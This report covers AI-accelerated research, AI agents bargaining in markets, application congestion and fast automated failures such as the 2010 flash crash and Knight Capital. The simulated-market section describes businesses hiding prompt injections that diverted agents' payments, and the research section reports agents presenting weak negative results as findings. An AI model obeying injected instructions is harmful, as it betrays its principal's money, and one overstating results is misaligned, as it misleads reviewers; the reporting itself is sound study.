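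Tadepalli's paper, published in October 2026, adds that AI capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough at the same time. Capability, in this model, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit total output, as in the earlier production function. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI work on half the tasks could raise research output at most 5.9-fold, as people moved to the other half. If only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more tasks and the supply of AI labour never grows.

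Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons by assuming that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. The resulting return on capability, which has the same role as *r*, is 3.45, well above 1. The return on efficiency is only 1.07. At that value, each doubling in the simple example above takes about 4% less time than the one before, so the doubling time halves after about fifteen doublings.

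Both numbers are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. The 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, on which estimates differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion.

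The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the loop could stall for lack of computers even if both conditions held. It also leaves out the possibility that AI could choose research directions better than any person, which could make progress faster than the model allows. The assumption about time horizons is also doubtful, because a short research task can be hard for an AI if it calls for judgement.

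### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted the research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and outsiders cannot check them because the company has not published them for each task. The share also doesn't measure speed. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

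OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company aims for a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less firm in the private version of the same document, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

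For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

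The estimated speedup depends on how METR measures it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but calls this substantially uncertain.

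Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. METR found no significant bottleneck to further progress, but according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding, so readers have to take it on trust.

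Anthropic's staff report productivity gains much larger than the increase in the overall pace of AI progress. Users of its most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had estimated in April that speeding up everything the staff do fourfold would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, that estimate implies that staff work makes up 57% of the process, so a twelvefold gain would make progress about 2.1 times as fast. This is close to METR's figure of 1.9, but the match may be luck, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small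 sample and how the questions were asked.

If the doubling from Mythos 5 to the newer model were accurate, it could also change the result for self-sustaining acceleration. The loop would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But the threshold applies to all research effort, including experiments, and a gain in staff productivity raises total effort by a smaller proportion.

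### Work that needs judgement

METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, in which a program can usually check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

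The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those of the original researchers but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, so more speed would not have helped them.

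In the agents' own checks, AI reviewers read the drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Both companies have since released stronger models. Even so, if agents do the engineering but people still choose the questions and decide when to start again, the result helps explain how Anthropic's staff could report a twelvefold gain while its models improved only twice as fast.

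### Which fields speed up first

Fields in which automatic tests or proof checkers can check the results should speed up first, because an agent can make thousands of attempts without waiting for a person to review them. Cunningham and colleagues expect the early gains in software, games and mathematics, and suggest that long-standing mathematical puzzles could be solved while less tidy fields hardly change. MacAskill and Moorhouse add fields that rely on simulation, such as computational biology.

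Even these fields may speed up only in bursts. Within AI research, agents can easily test whether a change makes a model cheaper to run, but testing whether a new design is better takes an expensive training run. Easy improvements also run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

Medicine should be among the last fields to speed up, because researchers running a trial have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Particle physics is slow because its experiments need very large and expensive machines. In both fields, faster analysis can get more out of each experiment but cannot replace it.

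Construction requires both physical work and permission. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to take over most skilled manual work eventually, but people would have to help build the first capable ones. Robots would also not remove local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI research is one of the fastest fields, but it depends on data centres for its computing, so delays in construction, one of the slowest, can hold it back.

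## Trade, bargaining and paperwork when effort costs almost nothing

Local opposition to a data centre is partly a bargaining problem. If the developer gains more from building than the neighbours lose, it could pay them enough to accept the noise and still be better off. But somebody would have to find every affected household, learn what each would accept, write the terms and enforce them. Economists call the cost of this work a transaction cost, and a deal is worth making only if the parties' combined gain is greater than that cost.

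In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because an employer who hires staff avoids bargaining afresh over every task. In 1960, he argued that if bargaining were free, a polluter and the people it harms could settle the matter between themselves. Much of what prevents such deals is the human time they take. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note that learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its word are mostly human labour, and that AI agents may do all four very cheaply. They expect this to change what firms make themselves and what they buy. Some people don't want to be spared all this effort, though. In slides for a talk on the same work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) cite Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes, an errand he enjoyed for its own sake.

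### A deal too small for two people

Suppose a resident is out for the evening and would let a stranger use her parking space for anything over $3. A driver nearby would pay up to $8, so a deal would create $5 of value for them to share. If each needs ten minutes to find the other, agree on a price and arrange payment, and each values an hour at $24, they would each give up $4 of time, or $8 in total, to gain $5 between them.

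Two agents might do the same work for 10 cents each in computing, which leaves $4.80 of the gain. If each principal spends a minute approving the terms, $4 is left. Six minutes each would use up the whole gain. The agents also need to learn what their principals want. A ten-minute interview would cost each person $4 in time, and an equal share of the gain is $2 a deal, so each needs two such deals to cover it. The saving therefore depends more on how little time the principals spend on each deal than on how fast the agents exchange messages, and if a principal insists on reading every offer, bargaining soon becomes too expensive again.

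Shahidi and colleagues think deals like this one, which nobody would otherwise have attempted, may matter more than the existing errands that agents take over. They also expect agents to bargain differently. People want to finish a negotiation because it takes up their time. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. For example, it could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

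### Bargaining with a whole street

The most ambitious version of the argument applies Coase's reasoning to pollution, noise and planning. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines an agent planning a delivery lorry's route. The agent of a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for diesel fumes on their street, and the lorry's agent decides whether to pay this "clean air fee" or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to clear her a path. Ten thousand residents could also form a coalition almost instantly and set a single price for accepting a factory's emissions. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects such bargaining to replace many blanket rules, which treat trivial and serious harms alike.

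Even when bargaining takes almost no effort, who pays whom depends on who holds the rights at the start. If the residents have a right to clean air, the lorry's owner has to pay them, and if the owner has a right to drive there, the residents have to pay the owner to stay away. Krier accepts that allocating these rights is a political choice and that it can change the outcome as well as the payments, because a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply just to get cash. He also says courts are still needed to enforce the agreements, and suggests that governments could give people on low incomes vouchers for agents.

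A harder problem is the holdout, an owner who demands an absurd price because a project cannot go ahead without everyone's consent. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software turns the figures into a single offer, and every owner receives the same price. He argues that owners would then gain nothing by exaggerating, but the owner whose figure sets the price still can. Suppose two owners would accept $1,000 each and a third $4,000, so the developer must pay each of them $4,000. If the third claims $5,000 and the developer is willing to pay $15,000 in total, the third owner gains an extra $1,000 by lying. The lie might also make the deal fail, but holdouts have always taken that risk, and faster agents do not change the incentive.

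Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they claim. At 1% a year, for example, an owner who priced a house at $10 million to block a development would owe $100,000 each year. This could work, but somebody would need the authority to impose the tax, and the bargain would no longer be purely private.

In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funder, Obadia (2026) describes AI as "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a planned first test with real people, in which agents would introduce attendees to one another, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions.

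### Agent economies and high-frequency negotiation

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when many such agents trade with one another. It calls a set of linked digital markets for agents a "sandbox economy" and classifies it in two ways. A sandbox economy can be intentional, meaning somebody designed it, or emergent, meaning it grew up as people adopted agents. It can also be permeable or impermeable, depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other.

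A laboratory market where agents trade imaginary goods is intentional and impermeable. At the other extreme, an emergent and fully permeable agent economy consists of agents buying and selling in the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead there, and they worry that a crisis among agents could then spread to people, as is thought to have happened with automated trading in the 2010 flash crash. Sealing the agents off completely would make their market useless, but a partial barrier is possible, such as a separate currency for agents with some human oversight of its exchange into dollars. However, permeability results from the choices of many people and firms, so none of them can reduce it alone.

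They also foresee "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents make and revise deals far more often than the people they act for could. In preliminary studies, more capable assistants have tended to negotiate better deals for their users, and this advantage adds up over many deals. An advantage of 20 cents a deal is worth $1 a month to someone who makes five deals a month, and $200 to someone whose agent makes a thousand.

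Whether speed itself wins better terms depends on how the bargaining works. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns to propose how to split a sum, and the sum loses value for them with each round of delay. If it keeps a fraction *d*₁ of its value per round for the party who proposes first and *d*₂ for the other, the first party's share is

(1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

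If both parties lose 10% a round, the first party gets 53%. If an agent cuts the first party's loss from waiting to 1% a round while the other party still loses 10%, the first party's share rises to 92%. That advantage disappears when both sides have such agents, and the first party's share falls to about 50%.

Faster rounds alone favour neither party in this model, because both lose less by waiting a round. The split then depends on which principal loses more from an hour's delay. For example, a tenant who has to move by Friday is in a weak position no matter how quickly her agent writes.

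Speed helps more when it lets an agent approach more people. If sellers' quotes for a job are spread evenly between $80 and $120, the lowest of *n* quotes averages 80 + 40/(*n* + 1) dollars. A person with time to ask three sellers pays $90 on average, and an agent that asks 39 pays $81. Most of the saving comes from the first few quotes, but all 39 sellers have to answer the agent's request.

### What agents did in a simulated market

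In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated market to see how well current agents trade. Every customer and business had an agent. The customers' agents could search for businesses, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. One version of the market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and another had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times. The businesses were Mexican restaurants or building contractors, all with invented data.

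Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as outdoor seating, and an order that lacked any of them was worth nothing. A complete order was worth twice the average price of its items. For example, a customer who wanted outdoor seating and paid $18 for a meal that normally costs $20 gained $22 ($40 minus $18) if the restaurant had it, and lost $18 if it didn't. The sum of these gains and losses measured how well the market served its customers.

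Even when the better models had to write their own search queries, their customers ended up better off than if they had always bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because the agents asked about features that the listings left out. When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. This supports the Coasean argument, since asking a restaurant about its seating is the sort of small task that a person might skip.

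When the initial search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the longer list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. These agents could not make use of 100 options, although the ability to consider thousands is one of the main reasons to expect gains from agents.

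Agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at ten to thirty times. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 agents hired contractors. They took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Even there, a contractor who makes $10 on each job would gain $4.67 per request on average by replying first instead of third. That gives the contractor a strong reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better work, much as trading firms do to be first in the queue.

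It is less clear how much this bias harms customers. In a companion test of whether agents prefer whatever a search lists first, the three businesses were identical. If the competing offers were equally good too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the bias helps explain why longer lists led to worse purchases, because a larger number of poorly matched businesses had a chance to reply early. The agents never learned from earlier purchases, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. A principal who knew about the problem could tell an agent to wait for three offers.

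Some businesses in the simulation cheated by inventing awards and customer reviews, or by hiding text in their descriptions that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent (prompt injection). An agent that talks to 300 strangers gives each of them a chance to try this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tricks, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often sent every payment to the cheating business.

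### Real goods and real payments

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested similar trading with real belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and then their agents traded on the company's messaging system without consulting them. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

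The median price was $12, so the effort of ordinary haggling would offset much of the gain from a deal. With 186 deals among 69 people, each person took part in about 5.4 on average, so a ten-minute interview works out to less than two minutes per deal. In a survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were volunteers at an AI company, trading with colleagues and using money they had been given, so they had little reason to cheat.

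Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. Participants were not told until the end which version was real or how the versions differed. In two of the three, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same person made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Across all four versions, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on prices.

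The system gave agents their turns at random, so none of them could win by replying first, and the price gap is evidence that better agents have an advantage apart from speed. People with the weaker model did not notice that they were worse off. Participants rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Someone who delegates to save time has no easy way to find out what a better agent would have achieved.

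Outside such experiments, the main data on agents paying each other come from x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025) describes how it works. An agent requests data from a website, which replies with "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers reserved long ago but hardly anyone used. The reply includes the price and where to send the money. The agent signs a payment and attaches it to a second request, and the website has the payment recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, before sending the data. Fees on some blockchains are low enough to make this practical for very small sums, whereas a card payment with a fixed fee of 30 cents would make no sense for a one-cent purchase.

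*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the hundreds of millions of x402 payments don't prove that an agent economy already exists, although supporters cite them as proof. An intermediary covers the blockchain fee, so a company that wants to look busy can pay itself repeatedly at almost no cost, and the public record doesn't identify who controls each side of a payment. The count would be better evidence of demand if each payment had cost something to make.

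### When a person has to read the result

Writing a job application, a legal claim, a comment on a proposed rule or a bug report has long taken effort, so most people wrote one only if they thought it had a reasonable chance of succeeding. That gave employers, courts, public agencies and software maintainers a filter that nobody had designed. A reader commenting on Krier's essay objects to the whole Coasean argument on the grounds that some effort is useful, because it shows that a person is serious or able.

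Suppose a job is worth $5,000 more to someone than their next best option, and a tailored application takes an hour that they value at $25. Applying makes sense if their chance of getting the job is above one in 200. If an agent writes the application for 25 cents, that threshold falls to one in 20,000.

An employer who has five hours and spends three minutes on each application can read 100. If 1,000 arrive and the employer reads 100 at random, the strongest candidate has a one-in-ten chance of being seen. Applicants who realise this have a reason to send more applications, which makes the odds worse for everyone.

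Shahidi and colleagues support their warning about such congestion with a June 2025 *New York Times* report headlined "Employers Are Buried in A.I.-Generated Résumés". They also cite research finding that algorithmic help with writing applications made job seekers noticeably more likely to be hired. These findings are compatible because help with writing gives an applicant an advantage over applicants without it, but if everyone has help, employers receive more and better-written applications for the same number of jobs.

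The software company described earlier, which aimed to double its output, had the same problem internally because code changes increased faster than the number of people reviewing them. The company paid for both the writing and the reviewing, so it had a reason to balance them, and it automated much of the review. A job applicant lacks that reason because the employer pays for the time spent reviewing applications.

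AI agents that browse the web on someone's behalf can request far more pages than people do, and website owners pay for the traffic. In 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a "pay-per-crawl" service that lets owners charge automated visitors for access.

Congestion is worse where the recipient is not allowed to stop reading. A court cannot turn away a valid claim because it has already had 200 that month, the way an employer can close a vacancy after 200 applications. American federal agencies have to respond to significant public comments on a proposed rule. Officials can set aside thousands of identical letters at once, but not if agents write each comment differently. Volunteers who maintain free software are free to ignore bug reports, but they risk missing a real security hole.

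### Fees, identity checks and AI screening

A fee makes sending an application cost something again without anyone wasting an hour. With a $1 fee, the applicant in the example above needs at least a one-in-5,000 chance of success to make applying worthwhile, ignoring the 25 cents for writing. Someone with a 5% chance would hardly notice the fee, but a thousand hopeless applications would cost $1,000. Shahidi and colleagues expect social media sites to charge for posts in the same way. But rich and poor people alike can spend an hour on an application, while $25 is harder for poor people to find. For courts and public consultations, a fee high enough to stop mass filing could also exclude people with a right to be heard. Refunding the fee for genuine claims would reduce this problem, though somebody would still have to decide which claims were genuine.

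Identity checks stop one person from posing as many. Requiring an account is a weak check because a banned user can open another one. Proof of personhood is stronger. The World Foundation's system, for example, scans people's irises to confirm that each user is a different human being. But platforms can't rely on proof of personhood until it is very widely adopted. Identity checks also don't stop a real person from sending a thousand applications unless the platform sets a limit. If each verified person could apply for only 20 jobs a month, employers could again treat an application as a sign that the applicant had chosen this job over others.

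AI screening saves employers reading time but leaves applications as easy to write as before. Suppose ten out of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and a screening system passes 90% of the suitable ones and 5% of the rest. The employer then has about 58 applications to read, nine of them from suitable people, which takes just under three hours. If more unsuitable people apply, bringing the total to 10,000, the same system passes about 509 applications, which take 25 hours to read. As applications get easier to write, the system therefore has to become more accurate just to keep the employer's workload constant. It also has to resist applicants who hide instructions in their documents, as the cheating restaurants did in the simulation.

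An AI interviewer can require effort from applicants as well as judge it, because they have to attend. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment suggesting that job seekers can do better with AI interviewers than with human ones. The interview would stop filtering applicants by effort once they could send an agent in their place.

Agents might also remove the need for mass applications. In 1962, the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a method called deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice, until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. In the final result, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches. Few markets use the method because people would have to rank hundreds of options.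 Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could work out these rankings from a conversation. Applicants would then gain nothing from mass applications, but a whole market would have to agree to use the method.

### Which effect is larger

The earlier example of the sellers' quotes shows how the same behaviour can be useful or wasteful. Assume that sellers who quote less can do the job at lower cost, so matching a buyer with one of them saves resources and doesn't just transfer money from seller to buyer. Preparing a quote takes five minutes of a person's time, worth $2, while an agent does it for 2 cents.

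| Quotes requested | Average lowest quote | Cost of answering, by people | Cost of answering, by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $90 | $6 | $0.06 |
| 9 | $84 | $18 | $0.18 |
| 39 | $81 | $78 | $0.78 |

Getting 39 quotes instead of three saves the buyer $9 on the job. The extra quotes cost sellers $72 if people prepare them and 72 cents if agents do. A buyer who gets quotes free will ask for all 39 either way. If the buyer had to pay for each quote, the best number would be three or four when people prepare them and about 44 when agents do. Where both kinds of seller exist, charging buyers for each request therefore works better than setting a fixed limit, because buyers can request quotes from more of the sellers who can answer cheaply.

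The gains from easier bargaining should outweigh the congestion where both sides use agents and either can withhold its attention or charge for it, as with parking spaces, second-hand goods and small purchases of data. Congestion should be the larger effect where messages are free to send and a person has to read them. The evidence for congestion comes from ordinary workplaces. The evidence for the gains is promising, but it comes from a simulation and one company's staff, and we can't tell from the x402 count how much of this trade happens elsewhere.

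Congestion is also likely to arrive before most of the new bargains do. An applicant can start using an agent without anyone else's agreement, but Krier's clean air fee needs agents on both sides, a legal right to charge, a way to pay and a court to enforce the deal. Employers and officials will therefore have to restore their filters first, and AI screening is the remedy they can adopt without changing the law or persuading anyone else to join. The applicant's agent then writes to the employer's agent, and neither the applicant nor the employer reads most of what the agents exchange.

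## Failures that finish before anyone can react

An employer whose agent rejects good applicants may lose a few candidates but can correct the agent next month. When agents handle payments, share orders or computer systems, the damage may be complete before the principal knows anything is wrong. The control delay is then longer than the reaction window, and the remedy depends on whether the principal spends most of that delay noticing the problem, deciding what to do or stopping the agent.

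How much harm results depends on how it builds up during the delay. Suppose a faulty process loses *c* dollars a minute at human pace. If an agent runs it at a speed ratio of *s* and people take *D* minutes to stop it, the loss is

*L* = *c* × *s* × *D*

Some harmful actions set off more of the same, as when a falling share price triggers sales that push it lower still. Suppose the rate of loss doubles every *T* minutes at human pace, and *a* is the loss in the first of these periods. Then

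*L* = *a* × (2^(*sD*/*T*) − 1)

The table compares two processes at human pace that each lose $1,000 in the first minute.

| Control delay | Steady loss | Loss that doubles every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 5 minutes | $5,000 | $31,000 |
| 10 minutes | $10,000 | $1.02 million |
| 20 minutes | $20,000 | $1.05 billion |

Reacting in nine minutes instead of ten reduces a steady loss by a tenth but halves one that doubles every minute. An agent that works twice as fast does in ten minutes what used to take twenty, so its principal moves from the third row to the fourth even with the same reaction time. A firm that can bear a thousand times the loss can wait a thousand times as long if the loss is steady, but only about ten minutes longer if it doubles every minute. Real losses eventually stop doubling because nothing is left to sell or break, so the formula describes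 only the early part, when people could still limit the damage.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share trading became too fast for humans to react to long before AI agents existed. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the best-known failure. The Can Turtles Fly blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints much of the report's summary.

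Prices had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract worth about $50,000 whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., the waiting offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. It finished in 20 minutes. The company had earlier sold the same number of contracts partly by hand, which took more than five hours.

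High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batches. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 in total. Because the fund's program set its pace by trading volume, this activity made it sell faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. Offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7% in those 15 seconds, nine times the rate of the previous four minutes.

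Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange operator CME, described a price drop of 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about 500 milliseconds. CME Group added that the last six points of the drop took five milliseconds, and that an eye blink takes 300 to 400 milliseconds.

At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so the market recovered while absorbing more than half of the original sale. This suggests that a temporary shortage of buyers mattered more than the size of the sale.

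The five-second pause allowed more time to react, but people still took as long as before to respond. Five seconds is barely enough to read a screen, so many of the new orders probably came from other programs.

Other automatic pauses made things worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell individual shares had set their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the risk. Staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, how much their firm had lost and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe that they had not heard about. Many firms withdrew, while others went back to trading by hand and could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume.

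Orders for some shares then met only placeholder quotes, which nobody had expected to be used, and trades went through at one cent or at $100,000. Each firm's pause was sensible on its own, but the pauses together removed the buyers that the market needed. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

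### The dispute over causes

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the flash crash had "no one culprit". Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that the regulators had produced impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identify the account behind each E-Mini trade and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When a price was about to move, these traders were much more likely than traditional market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at the old price. Slower traders then had to accept a worse price.

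Kirilenko and colleagues argue that this makes it more expensive for market makers to stay in the market, so they hold smaller positions and can absorb less of a sudden sale. On this view, speed is one reason buyers withdraw, so the two explanations are compatible. But the researchers could not measure the cost to market makers directly, because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

Another suspect emerged in 2015, when American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who had placed large orders that he planned to cancel. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the CFTC considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Whoever started the fall, its last and steepest part was too fast for anyone to stop by hand.

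### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost over $460 million through a fault, although senior staff saw the effects almost immediately. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how this happened.

In the preceding days, Knight had installed new software on the system that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter without retesting the old code.

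After the market opened at 9:30, the server kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping the system after one minute would have saved about $450 million, and stopping it after ten would have saved about $358 million.

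The even rate is an assumption, because the total is what Knight eventually lost on the positions. The fault also got worse partway through, when staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working and the old code started sending orders from those as well. If the loss per minute rose as a result, an early stop would have saved even more.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account at the open, so most of the delay came from working out what was wrong and what to do. The account collected trades from several sources, and the monitoring screen did not show the account's limits and could not keep up with the volume. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. European trading rules now require a kill switch, but one would not have helped Knight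 until somebody decided to use it.

Knight could have found the fault before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 that morning, nearly an hour and a half before the open, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code in an error message. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The account also had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The mistaken positions grew to $6.65 billion, at an average of about $148 million a minute, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect within a second. A limit that low might also have interrupted ordinary business. A $200 million limit would have stopped orders after about 80 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $14 million, assuming the same ratio of loss to position.

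### When automatic halts work

The exchange's five-second pause was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Knight lacked one. People decide in advance what should trigger the halt, so nobody has to notice the problem or choose a response while it is happening. But a circuit breaker only helps if the failure crosses its threshold. The flash crash triggered none of the existing market-wide circuit breakers, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*.

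In 2010, the SEC added a five-minute pause for any large stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but could be too short after major news. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an auction, so that buyers and sellers submit their orders together instead of racing one another.

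Trading pauses had less encouraging results on 24 August 2015, when American exchanges halted trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times. Many of the pauses were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when they could not get reliable prices for the shares it held.

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. Critics blamed a "magnet effect", in which people who expect a halt hurry to sell before trading stops.

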